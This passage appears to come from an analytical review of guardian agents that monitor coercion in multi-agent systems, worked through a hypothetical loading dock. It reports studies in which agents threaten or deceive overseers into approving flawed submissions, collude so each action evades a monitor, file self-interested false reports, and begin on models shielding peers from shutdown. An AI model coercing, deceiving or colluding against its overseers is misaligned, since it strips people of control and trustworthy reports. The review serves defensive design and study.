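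Some of these rules are structural, so ordinary code can check them. A program can reject a message that is in the wrong format or that passes between two agents with no permission to talk. Other rules are semantic, so a language model has to read the message and compare it with the charter. In one test case, a request to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for the records of every student. The request passed the structural checks because its format was correct and the two agents were allowed to talk, but the semantic check blocked it.

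Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six task sets. With agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, it reduced the overall rate of successful attacks from 27.1 to 4.8 per cent. The agents' performance on harmless tasks stayed within the normal range for unguarded agents. But more than half of the attack cases involved a single agent, and much of the improvement came from checks on instrumentable agents. G couldn't use those checks on A or B.

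The results for ACIArena, a collection of attacks that spread from agent to agent, are more informative about the dock. Attacks succeeded in 24.0 per cent of cases without protection and in 23.8 per cent with only the checks on each agent's own activity. The semantic charter checks alone reduced the rate to 12.0 per cent, while the structural checks alone reduced it to 22.3 per cent. For these attacks, interpreting a message in light of the sender's role seems to matter more than controlling which agents can talk to each other.

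The same should be true of coercion. A has permission to message B and to file reports, so structural checks would not flag its threat. A semantic rule could say that no agent may offer to drop, delay or withhold a report in return for a slot. That rule is much narrower than "do not coerce", and G could apply it without working out whether B overstayed. It would also cover a threat to file a true report made to gain an unrelated advantage, which the test for coercion leaves to a separate rule.

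But the owner has to think of such rules in advance. A charter that mentions only reports wouldn't cover a threat to spread rumours about B's firm among its customers. For the experiments, Kachuee and colleagues had an AI coding tool draft the charters from each collection's documentation and sample cases, so the tool had good information about the cases the charters would face. The owner of a new dock would have less. The researchers also assume that whoever writes the charters is trustworthy, and the firms using the dock might not agree.

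### Modelling the whole network

Some monitors look for unusual behaviour without written rules. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes a system of the same name, mainly a monitor, that models a group discussion as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Every agent gets a new point in each round, and a line connects two points when one agent reads what another wrote in the previous round.

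GUARDIAN first converts each agent's answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network then compresses the current graph, together with the graphs of earlier rounds, and tries to reconstruct it from the compressed version. Typical behaviour is easy to reconstruct and unusual behaviour isn't. The network learns by reducing a weighted sum of two errors,

αL_content + (1 − α)L_links

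where L_content measures how badly it reconstructs the answers, L_links measures how badly it reconstructs the connections, and α sets the balance between them. The agent with the largest errors gets the highest anomaly score, and the system excludes it from later rounds. Nobody has to supply labelled examples of bad behaviour.

Zhou and colleagues presented the system at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They tested it on groups of three to seven agents that answered questions together. Some agents had made up facts, and others had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. In groups of four, the system correctly identified a faulty agent between 67 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the questions and the type of fault. These percentages give extra weight to early rounds, when an error has had less time to spread.

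With GPT-4o agents and one saboteur, GUARDIAN raised the share of correct answers on a set of mathematics problems from 45.2 per cent under plain debate to 72.1 per cent. This was only slightly better than the 70.3 per cent reached by an existing method that selects the most useful agents and has no special defence. Using information from earlier rounds didn't always help. In the tests on made-up facts, with GPT-3.5, GUARDIAN's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 56.2 per cent with four agents to 45.5 per cent with seven, while a version that looked only at the current round rose from 49.3 to 53.2 per cent.

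The paper also tests a simpler guardian called an "inspector", a language model that reads each message and rewrites those it considers faulty. With GPT-4o agents and one saboteur, the inspector reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 70.2 to 38.6 per cent, presumably because it rewrote good answers as well as bad ones. A guardian that edited messages at the dock could similarly turn an honest refusal from B into something B never meant to send.

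A graph is useful for representing coercion because it can show which agents contact each other, which give way and what happens afterwards. GUARDIAN would be poorly suited to the dock, though. Its agents all work on the same question, so an agent that differs from the rest is often wrong. At the dock, A and B have different goals and should disagree. If A had intimidated every agent except B, B would be the unusual one, and GUARDIAN might exclude the only agent that resisted.

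GUARDIAN could also come to treat routine coercion as normal, like any detector of departures from past behaviour. It wasn't designed to monitor a network for coercion. A monitor that did so would need to track reports, transfers and refusals as well as messages, and have some record of what each agent is entitled to.

Another approach looks inside the agent for signs that it will fail. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) uses "rogue" to mean an agent whose mistakes could ruin a joint task, usually because it is confused. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the researchers measured how spread out those probabilities were when the agent chose an action. A classifier used this measure of uncertainty to predict failure, and the system restarted the conversation when failure looked likely.

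In a game where two agents had to identify a culprit from shared clues, one restart raised the share of games solved by about 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The method probably wouldn't detect a coercer, because a coercer can be quite certain about what it is doing. It might detect a target that hesitates after a threat, but Barbi and colleagues didn't test that. G would also need the probabilities from B's model, which B's owner would have to share with the dock.

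### Threats that nobody states

The designs differ in which parts of a coercive exchange they could reveal. The assessments in the table are based on how each design works, since the tests above didn't measure any of this directly.

| Design | Explicit threat in a message | False report after a refusal | Ordinary request backed by past punishment | Pressure divided among several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
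| Judging each action alone | Yes | Only if it can check the report | No | No |
| Judging with each agent's history | Yes | Yes, if it can check the report | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Modelling the network over time | Only if the message is unusual | Possibly, if it includes reports | Possibly, unless punishment has become routine | Possibly, if it can tell who works together |
| Sentinels in several positions | Yes | Yes, if one can check the report | Only if they share records | Only if they share records |
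| Written charters | Yes, if a charter forbids it | Yes, if a charter forbids it | Only with a history | Only if a rule covers groups |

Reports had followed all three of B's refusals and none of its twenty agreements when A politely requested a slot. A monitor that sees only this request has nothing to flag. With the history, G can calculate how likely the pattern is by chance. If the three reports had fallen at random among the 23 requests, the chance that all three would follow refusals is 1 in 1,771.

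That evidence is weaker than it looks if G searches everywhere for such patterns, because the base-rate problem returns. A dock with 100 agents has 9,900 combinations of one agent asking and another answering. If each combination had the same number of requests, refusals and reports, about six would show this pattern by chance.

The pattern can also have an innocent cause. On busy days, B may both refuse to give up its slots and overstay in its bays. True reports would then follow its refusals even though A intended no pressure. G can separate the two explanations by checking whether the reports are true, which is again more useful than reading the messages more closely.

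When B is deterred from booking a bay, G has even less evidence. G could only notice that B has stopped booking certain bays, and B's owner may simply have changed its delivery route.

### Pressure from several agents

When several agents take part in coercion, the history of any one pair can look innocent. One agent might only make polite requests to B for slots, while another from the same firm files misconduct reports against B. G would find the connection only if it compared what both agents did to B. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three, so searching every group would turn up many coincidences.

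Hagag and colleagues found this weakness in a test of collusion. Two agents secretly cooperated to damage the software they shared, and each one's actions could look acceptable when viewed separately. The attack succeeded in 30 per cent of runs both without any defence and with the simple monitor, and in 34 per cent with the guardian. The guardian probably didn't make things worse, because the margin of error on its result runs from about 22 to 48 per cent. The methods that had worked so well against a single saboteur gave no measurable protection against two agents acting together.

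A longer memory alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the guardian had a history to draw on. It still judged whether the current action was acceptable, but the harm existed only in the combination of actions.

This failure seems more likely to carry over to coercion than the success against the lone saboteur. The success depended on recognising bad code, which is weak evidence that a monitor can recognise a threat. The failure came from judging actions separately, and a guardian that judged threats separately would have the same weakness.

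Other results on collusion are less clear. TAMAS, one of the collections that Kachuee and colleagues used, mixes collusion with four other kinds of attack. With MAS-Guard, the overall rate of successful attacks fell from 7.6 to 2.5 per cent, but that figure doesn't show whether the system stopped the collusion. In another test by Hagag and colleagues, colluding agents tried to get more than their fair share of software tasks but gained no measurable advantage even without a defence, so there was no measurable gain for a guardian to prevent.

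The dock's owner could require every agent to declare which firm it works for. G could then treat all of a firm's agents as one party and compare that party's requests with its reports. This would reveal a firm that splits a threat between two of its agents, but not two firms that have privately agreed to help each other.

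## What should a guardian do once it has found coercion?

Suppose G flags A's message to B as a threat. Even a fairly accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms, so G will often act against an agent that has done nothing wrong. The possible responses differ in how much they harm a wrongly flagged agent and in whether G can undo that harm.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, b the harm a response prevents if A really threatened B, and c the harm it does if A didn't. Responding does more good than harm when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, that is, when p is above c/(b + c). Holding a message for a few minutes might save B the 4 points it would lose by giving in, and cost an honest sender half a point. G should then hold the message whenever p is above 0.5/4.5, or 11 per cent. Suspending A for a week might save other agents 20 points but cost an innocent firm 200, so p should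 be above 200/220, or 91 per cent. In the earlier base-rate example, 15 per cent of alarms were right. That is enough to justify holding a message but nowhere near enough to justify a suspension. (Suspensions may also deter future threats, which would add to b and lower their threshold.)

| Response | If A threatened B | If A did nothing wrong | Can G undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the message | B never sees the threat | An honest request arrives late | Yes, unless the slot has gone |
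| Void the transfer | B gets its slot back | A loses a slot it got fairly | Only until the slot's time has passed |
| Compensate B | B recovers its loss | B gets money it isn't owed | Yes, if B can repay |
| Remove A's leverage | The threatened report loses its force | A's honest reports take longer | Yes, apart from the delay |
| Fine A | A pays for trying | An innocent firm pays | Yes, with a refund |
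| Suspend A | A makes no threats at the dock for a while | A's firm misses deliveries | No |
| Exclude A | A makes no more threats at the dock | A's firm may lose its business there | Hardly |

### Undoing the threat

Withholding a message is easy, but G should tell A when it does so. If A doesn't know that G stopped the threat, it may take B's silence for a refusal and file the false report anyway. G also has to be careful not to delay warnings. If A was only telling B that the owner fines anyone who stays past nine, a delay could get B fined.

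Voiding the transfer helps when G discovers the threat late. However, it leaves B still facing A's threat, as it was before it gave in, so G would have to deal with the false report as well. B could also abuse the remedy by selling a slot and then, after finding a better offer, claiming that A had forced the sale, so G needs more evidence than B's word.

If a lorry has already used the slot, G can only compensate B. The payment should equal B's loss of 4 points, because a larger one would give B a reason to provoke or fabricate threats. If the dock pays, A loses nothing if G is mistaken, but A and B could stage threats and share the money.

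Removing A's leverage means taking away its ability to hurt B. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls such restrictions "capability sanctions" and gives examples that include closing communication channels and revoking access to tools. G can restrict only what the dock provides, but that includes the reporting system, so G could hold A's reports about B until it has compared them with the gate log. Banning A's reports completely would go too far, since B could then overstay in A's bays without consequence.

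This is probably the best first response to the threat at the dock, because a false report would then do no harm beyond delaying an innocent A. Like the report checks described earlier, it works only against threats within G's reach.

### Penalties and who pays them

The remaining responses in the table are sanctions, which are penalties G imposes on an agent for breaking the rule. Unlike blocking, they can deter A, but they also make errors more harmful. If G fined the sender 6 points for each of the 585 alarms in the base-rate example, it would collect 540 points from agents that made threats and 2,970 from agents that didn't. G should confirm a threat before it fines anyone, even if it can refund the fine.

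Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which pricing agents on competing platforms learned to keep their prices high. The researchers added a penalty to the agents' learning rule whenever a platform charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared at the highest penalties. The simulation tested collusion rather than coercion, and the penalty required access to the agents' learning rule. G has no such access to A, so a fine has to work through A's owner.

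For more serious cases, Idowu and colleagues propose three levels of exclusion. Under soft exclusion, A could still use the dock, but only at quiet hours, with fewer trading partners and under closer scrutiny. The next levels are hard exclusion, which would remove A for a fixed period, and permanent debarment. G could move up a level after repeated violations or when it has stronger evidence. Human institutions often choose temporary bans even for serious offences. The World Bank barred two construction companies for collusion combined with fraud or corruption, one for two years and the other for four and a half.

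A ban on an AI agent is also easy to evade. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a banned "Model A" with a slightly altered "Model A.1" and start again with a clean record. The dock's owner could avoid this by banning the firm, whose lorries are harder to disguise. But a mistaken ban would stop all the firm's deliveries, including those arranged by agents that G never suspected. Harsh penalties can also make honest agents too cautious. An agent that risks exclusion for an ambiguous message may stop asking for swaps that would help both sides.

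G could sometimes get better evidence by offering to reduce a penalty. Competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. In a European case against truck manufacturers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar immunity for the first agent that reports a collusive arrangement and hands over its logs. If two firms had secretly agreed to threaten B together, the offer would give each a reason to expose the other.

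Leniency could help targets too. Suppose B really did overstay, and A demands a slot in return for silence. B can't complain to G without admitting the overstay. If the dock cut the penalty for agents that report such demands, B would have less to lose by coming forward, and A's threat would be weaker.

### Correcting the agent instead

When a guardian controls the agents it watches, it can repair a misbehaving one without penalising it. *Enforcement Agents* (Tamang and Bora, 2025) tested this with simulated drones. Six drones guarded a small zone, and one, chosen at random, ignored intruders. Enforcement agents looked for drones that stayed passive near an enemy and switched them back to normal behaviour. A run succeeded if the drones kept the zone safe for 1,200 time steps.

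The paper reports a success rate of 0 per cent without an enforcement agent, 7.4 per cent with one and 26.7 per cent with two. Its log covers 30 runs for each arrangement. Only one run with a single enforcement agent succeeded, a rate of 3.3 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. With two enforcement agents, 8 of the 30 runs succeeded, which matches the reported figure.

With two enforcement agents, the faulty drone was corrected in 19 runs, but the zone still fell in 11 of them. In some of these, the correction may have come too late. The drone's offence was inaction, which has little in common with a threat, so the experiment mainly illustrates the value of wider coverage and quick intervention. G also couldn't correct A this way at the dock, because A belongs to another firm. G could ask A's owner to change A's instructions, then lift any suspension once the owner has done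 so.

### Leaving enforcement to the other agents

Enforcement doesn't have to come from a guardian. Before language-model agents were common, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a boycott by the agents that follow the rules. Their agents learned by trial and error to earn rewards. A detector identified the violators, and the compliant agents then learned to maximise

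R′ = R − wD

where R is an agent's own reward, D is the average reward of the detected violators, and w sets the strength of the boycott. A compliant agent therefore gained by reducing what violators earned, even at some cost to itself. Sun and colleagues assumed that at least 80 per cent of agents complied from the start. They report that the boycott changed the payoffs so that complying became an equilibrium for the others.

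At a dock with ten firms, eight might refuse to swap slots with A. Refusing to trade isn't coercion under the test suggested earlier, so their refusal wouldn't need the special permission that G's threats of suspension do. But agents that gain from A's losses might go further, for example by booking slots they don't need to keep A out. A boycott based on a mistaken detection could hurt A as much as a suspension, and no single agent could end it.

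A compromise is to let agents supply the evidence while a central system decides on the penalty. B may know about a threat that A sent outside the dock's channels, where G can't see it. But B competes with A and can book the bays that A would have used if G suspends A, so B has a reason to report A whether or not A did anything wrong.

### Reports as weapons

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when competing agents can report one another. They built three environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds.

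In the first environment, 16 to 64 marketing agents wrote social media posts for different products, and 64 simulated users each voted for the post they liked best. In the second, 16 to 64 chatbots competed in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished from a shared lake. Each environment had written rules, based on real policies, against things like deceptive advertising, harmful answers and unsustainable fishing, but the study did not examine coercion.

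Half the agents in each group were compliant and half were misaligned, meaning disposed to break the rules. The researchers made some agents misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others misaligned with prompts that ranged from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports against rivals.

Under the first enforcement rule, any report immediately removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

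The fine-tuned misaligned agents broke the written rules more often than the compliant ones, and in the marketing and chatbot environments a much larger share of their reports was false. Nobody had trained or told them to file false reports. One wrote in its reasoning that another agent's product competed with its own and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". The rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones, so it gave the compliant agents almost no protection.

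In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also out of self-interest. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that overfish, because they threaten its future catch. Agents with aggressive prompts filed so many false reports at the lake that most agents were gone within three rounds.

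The chatbot experiment probably encouraged reporting more than a real platform would. Its agents rarely reported anyone in early trials, so the researchers reminded them each round to consider whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Both kinds of agent received this reminder, so it doesn't explain why the misaligned ones filed more false reports.

A few of the misaligned agents went beyond reporting. Some marketing agents tried to intimidate competitors or asked others to report a third agent. At the lake, some agents threatened to report competitors as leverage. Their threats closely resemble A's threat against B, though nobody had instructed them to coerce. Ye and Steinhardt call these messages rare and give no rate for them. Still, the messages support the suspicion that the vending machine agents made few threats partly because they had no reporting system to threaten one another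 with.

### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then improved the rule in several steps. They first had a small language model check each report against the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, and the system removed the accused only if the model found a clear violation. The new rule did at least as well as the original everywhere, but agents still faced no penalty for false reports, so a misaligned agent could try again in the next round.

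The next version removed the reporter whenever the model rejected a report. This stopped repeated abuse quickly, but it also removed compliant agents that had made an honest mistake or that the small model had misjudged.

The researchers' main proposal gives each agent a reliability score instead. If an agent has filed v reports that the checker confirmed and f that it rejected, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

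A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused. The checker examines the case only when this total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but an agent with one rejected report has a score of 0.5, so a check requires a second report from that agent or another. After the check, the system updates the scores of all the agents that contributed to the total and resets it to zero.

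An agent could still protect its score by mixing true and false reports. To prevent this, the final version multiplies the weight of the first false report by k, the second by 2k, the third by 3k, and so on. The table shows scores calculated from Ye and Steinhardt's formulas with k = 3.

| Reports filed | Equal weights | False reports count three times | Penalty also rises each time |
|---|---|---|---|
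| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 20 true, 2 false | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, an agent that lies half the time keeps a score of about 0.5 indefinitely. With rising penalties, its reports soon have almost no weight, while a single report from an agent with two errors among 22 reports can still trigger a check.

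Ye and Steinhardt compared all five rules in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of four kinds of misaligned agent. They scored each rule by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns of results are for the fine-tuned misaligned agents.

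| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove authors of rejected reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The last rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and usually needed less checking than a system that examined every report. Removing agents whose reports were rejected worked best in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. The dock's owner won't know in advance what kind of agents will turn up, which is a reason to choose the rule with the best worst-case result.

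A reliability score also reduces A's leverage over B. As A files false reports, its later ones carry less weight, so B has less to fear from a threatened report, provided B can see A's score. However, the score changes only when A files a report. If B always gives in, A never has to file a false report and keeps a perfect record, so G would need to record confirmed threats as well as false reports.

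Rising penalties could become a problem over longer periods. If an honest agent is wrong, or the checker wrongly rejects its report, 5 per cent of the time, then with k = 3 its score would be about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in 15 rounds, but a dock that operates for years would have to let old errors expire. A firm could also restore the score to 0.67 by registering a new agent, which is another reason to attach records to firms rather than to individual agents.

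The study has other limits. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a sophisticated attacker could try to fool the checking model. Removal was their only penalty for breaking the environment's rules, and they counted an agent as a violator if it broke a rule even once. A guardian that could choose a milder response might do less damage when it was wrong.

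### Whether models punish the right agents

Peer enforcement could go further and let the agents impose penalties themselves. Economists have used the public goods game to study how people do this. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. In many versions, players can then pay to punish one another, and they usually contribute more when they have this option.

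In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group with sanctions or one without. Agents in the group with sanctions could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

In the human experiment used for comparison, players punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88, but a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model was bad at enforcement. Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B had almost nobody to punish, because they contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, about the same as people, and none of them contributed 5 or fewer.

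The agents that most needed sanctions tended to avoid them. Those running on o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 tokens on average and joined the group with sanctions 28 per cent of the time. A dock that let agents choose whether to accept a guardian could have the same problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models from early 2025, with at most five runs for each, so their results may not describe current agents.

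Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that punishment failed in a different way. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with and without a punishment stage, using six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Punishment lowered the models' contributions in the final round by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas in comparable human experiments it raised them by about 12 tokens out of 20.

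Three of the six model sizes punished agents more when they had contributed more. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as one would hope. Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge for being punished, but Teo found no sign of retaliation in the models. In two of the three sizes that punished high contributors more, the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

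The evidence on whom the models punish is weak. Teo's paper is a working draft that covers a single family of older models, and the pattern changed with the wording of the instructions. The software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer. The failure to raise contributions is more consistent, since it appeared at every model size.

Both games let players hurt one another at little loss to themselves, though neither experiment involved coercion. If agents at the dock could give up 1 point to take 3 from a rival, A could demand the slot from B by threatening to use the punishment system itself, instead of threatening a false report. Agents that can only report one another have less to threaten with, as long as G checks the reports before acting on them.

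## Can other agents pressure or win over the guardian?

Every agent at the dock has a reason to influence a guardian that can void a transfer or suspend a firm. A could threaten to file a false complaint about G with the dock's owner, who can replace G. It could also argue that its message to B was only a warning, or lie about what B did. G might also be lenient with A because they have long worked well together, even if A isn't trying to influence it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a guardian that enforces a rule against coercion. The closest evidence comes from tests of overseer agents and of models that grade other models.

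### Three kinds of review

Besides the scheduling experiment, Smith and colleagues had one agent seek an overseer's approval in three settings. In a privacy review, the overseer judged new product features against a data protection policy. In a code review, it judged software against a security policy. In a methodology review, it compared a research report with its preregistered plan. Every submission contained a flaw that called for rejection, and the overseer had the documents needed to find that flaw. The code reviewer could also run security tests that exposed it.

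Six models played the requesting agent and three played the overseer, giving 18 pairs. Each pair ran each scenario about 100 times under each of four instructions. One instruction told the requesting agent to present its submission neutrally and accept the decision. The other three told it to win approval by persuasion, by deception or by coercion. Under the coercion instruction, the requesting agent also had tools that could damage the overseer's record or a named person's career, and the overseer received an alert when the agent used them.

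When the requesting agent stayed neutral, overseers approved about 8 per cent of the flawed submissions. Smith and colleagues measured the rise above that level in two ways. The instruction effect compares all runs in which the agent was told to influence the overseer with all neutral runs. The attempt effect counts only runs in which the agent used the assigned kind of influence and broke none of its other rules. Runs in which the agent refuses to make threats therefore lower the instruction effect of coercion but are excluded from the attempt effect.

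The table shows the rise in approval in percentage points.

| Influence | Measure | All three reviews | Privacy | Code | Methodology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Attempt | 15.0 | 0 | 30 | 31 |
| Coercion | Instruction | 5.7 | −1 | 14 | 9 |
| Persuasion | Attempt | 17.7 | 14 | 28 | 8 |
| Persuasion | Instruction | 18.9 | 16 | 27 | 10 |
| Deception | Attempt | 35.5 | 44 | 35 | 12 |
| Deception | Instruction | 31.2 | 37 | 31 | 14 |

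Coercion had no detectable effect in the privacy review. Its two pooled figures differ so much largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the requesting role, refused to coerce in about 95 per cent of its runs. (That may be too high, since human annotators confirmed fewer than half of the refusals they checked.)

The estimated attempt effect of coercion is also probably too large. It uses only 20 per cent of the coercion runs but 91 per cent of the neutral ones, so the two groups may differ in more than the presence of a threat. Smith and colleagues therefore made another estimate from all the runs. The instruction to coerce raised the share of runs containing a threat by about 62 percentage points and the approval rate by 5.9 points. If threats caused the whole rise in approval, a threat would raise approval by 5.9 / 0.62, or between 9 and 10 points. But approval was also about 6 points above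 the neutral level in coercion runs without a threat, so something else must have contributed. Allowing for that reduces the estimate to about 6 points.

Part of the extra approval probably came from persistence. A neutral run ended with the overseer's first decision, but an agent instructed to influence the overseer could continue after a rejection, for up to eight messages in total. This affects the figures for persuasion and deception too. If A can reopen a case as often as it likes, G will sometimes reverse a correct decision, so requiring new evidence for every appeal would be sensible.

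### Threats that overseers set aside

Overseers usually recognised threats. When they rejected a submission after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on the assessment. They did so even when rejection put a named person at risk. No overseer rejected a submission because of the coercion itself, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13 per cent of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

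Setting a threat aside is good conduct for an overseer, whose job is to judge the submission. A guardian that did only this would neglect its job. If A threatens G with a false complaint, the threat itself breaches the dock's rule, and G should record it whatever it decides about the slot.

Agents that threatened more often did not win more approvals. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 made almost none, but both got approval 18 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened the overseer in every run and got approval in 13 and 12 per cent of them, respectively. Threats seem to have backfired in one pairing. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to coerce in the privacy review, Claude Sonnet 4.6's approval rate was 9 percentage points lower than in the neutral runs.

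Still, 943 approvals followed a threat. In nearly all of them, the overseer approved in its first reply or after the requesting agent had also argued its case. Smith and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why no overseer cited the threat in explaining its approval. The overseer may have approved because of the arguments alone. Or it may have given in to the threat, with the arguments providing a respectable reason to do so, as when a government wants to concede without appearing to back down.

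The overseers' silence about the threats is consistent with either explanation. An overseer in a short exchange has no obvious reputation to protect, which favours the simpler explanation, but a model trained on human writing might reproduce the human pattern anyway. Giving overseers identical arguments with and without a threat would help to show which is right. These runs can't show this because threats almost always came with arguments, and 42 per cent of the coercion runs also contained a false claim.

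The answer would affect how to build G. If threats influence its decisions, one component could log the threats and pass only the evidence to another component that decides the case. If only the arguments influence its decisions, that separation would achieve little, and G would need to get better at checking arguments.

### Lies and arguments

Measured by the instruction effect, deception raised approval more than five times as much as coercion. The result depended heavily on the overseer's model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to deceive in the privacy review, approval rose by 85 points with Gemma 4 31B as the overseer and by 83 points with GPT-5.4 mini, but fell by 10 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the code review, however, Sonnet's approval rate rose by 62.5 points when GPT-5.4 tried to deceive it. The dock's owner would therefore learn little from a general claim that a model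 resists deception, and would have to test G on disputes about slots and reports.

In the deception runs, overseers approved 43 per cent of submissions when the requesting agent made a demonstrably false claim and 27 per cent when it didn't. In the code review, the rates were nearly equal, at 48 and 44 per cent. There, overseers also accepted statements that their documents neither confirmed nor contradicted. G would have the same weakness if it accepted A's account of a missing gate record merely because nothing disproved it.

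The instruction for the persuasion runs prohibited invented facts, but 57 per cent of the runs contained a false claim anyway, and those runs produced 62 per cent of the approvals. The attempt effect excludes those runs and is still 17.7 points, so agents could get flawed submissions approved without any falsehood that the graders detected. G can't solve this by ignoring arguments, because an honest agent needs a way to show that G has made a mistake. Smith and colleagues give a similar reason for suggesting that persuasion may be the hardest of the three to guard against.

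The earlier deterrence calculation shows why the difference between threats and lies matters. With a fine of 6 points, threatening B is unprofitable for A only if G stops and fines more than 40 per cent of the threats. Suppose G catches 50 per cent. If A escaped 5.7 per cent of those cases by threatening G, G would still penalise about 47 per cent of A's threats against B. If A escaped 31.2 per cent by lying to G, the share would fall to about 34 per cent, and threatening B would be profitable again. The rises in approval won't carry over to the dock exactly, but they show how a guardian could resist every threat and still fail to deter coercion. An extra penalty for lying to G would help if G can detect the lies.

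### Negotiations that collapsed

The scheduling experiment described earlier suggests the same, although its target had no authority to judge anyone. The instruction to deceive raised the first assistant's average score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The instruction to coerce raised it by 0.04, and the instruction to persuade had no detectable effect, because so many negotiations ended without a meeting.

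The table groups the results by the model behind the second assistant. The first figure in each cell is the share of runs in which the first assistant got its preferred slot, and the second is the share that ended with no meeting.

| Second assistant | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1%, 62% | 53%, 25% | 13%, 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47%, 23% | 82%, 2% | 79%, 20% |
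| GPT-5.4 mini | 62%, 19% | 84%, 6% | 73%, 26% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely gave up the slot under coercion but did so in about half of the deception runs. The comparison is imperfect because the coercion runs were shorter and their instruction didn't allow the first assistant to concede. In 94 per cent of the persuasion runs, Sonnet offered an acceptable compromise, which the first assistant usually turned down.

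Deadlock left both principals without a meeting. An overseer is in a stronger position because the submission stays unapproved if it refuses to give in. The dock's owner could give G the same advantage by deciding who keeps a disputed slot while a case is open. A gains nothing by prolonging the dispute if B keeps the slot, but if G freezes it until it rules, A can make B lose it by arguing until the slot's time has passed.

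The remaining experiment tested only persuasion. Two research agents worked on related problems and posted their findings to a shared forum, and one had a hidden instruction to draw the other away from its assigned direction without inventing facts. This raised the share of runs in which the other agent substantially changed direction, by 21.4 percentage points. The effect ranged from undetectable when GPT-5.4 mini was the influencer to 67 points when Claude Opus 4.7 influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6. Monitors that share notes about suspicious agents might be open to the same influence, since one monitor's misleading notes could lead the others to pursue the wrong agent.

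### How exposed the overseers were

Smith and colleagues gave the requesting agents unusual power by letting them file reports against the overseer judging their requests. The dock's owner could avoid giving A this power by having a person check A's complaints before they can change G's record or permissions. A would then have less to threaten G with, and would probably have even less success than the coercing agents in these experiments.

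That change would not protect G from lies, because an agent can deceive an overseer without any special power over it. The deception results therefore seem more likely than the coercion results to carry over to a well-designed dock.

The requesting agents were also acting on instructions, and each conversation had only two participants. The study did not test whether several firms could pressure a guardian together, or whether several guardians could correct one another. The overseers also answered without first reasoning in writing, as the requesting agents did. A guardian that reasoned first might be harder to fool, but that remains to be tested.

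### Favouring another model

G might also go easy on A even if A doesn't try to influence it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models protect other models from being shut down. A "critic" agent had to grade another agent's work or manage files on a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The critic learned from company files, its prompt or a memory summary how well the two had worked together before. In one scenario, the company's figures showed steady losses. The company's guidelines therefore required the critic to give the lowest grade, a C, which meant the other agent would be shut down.

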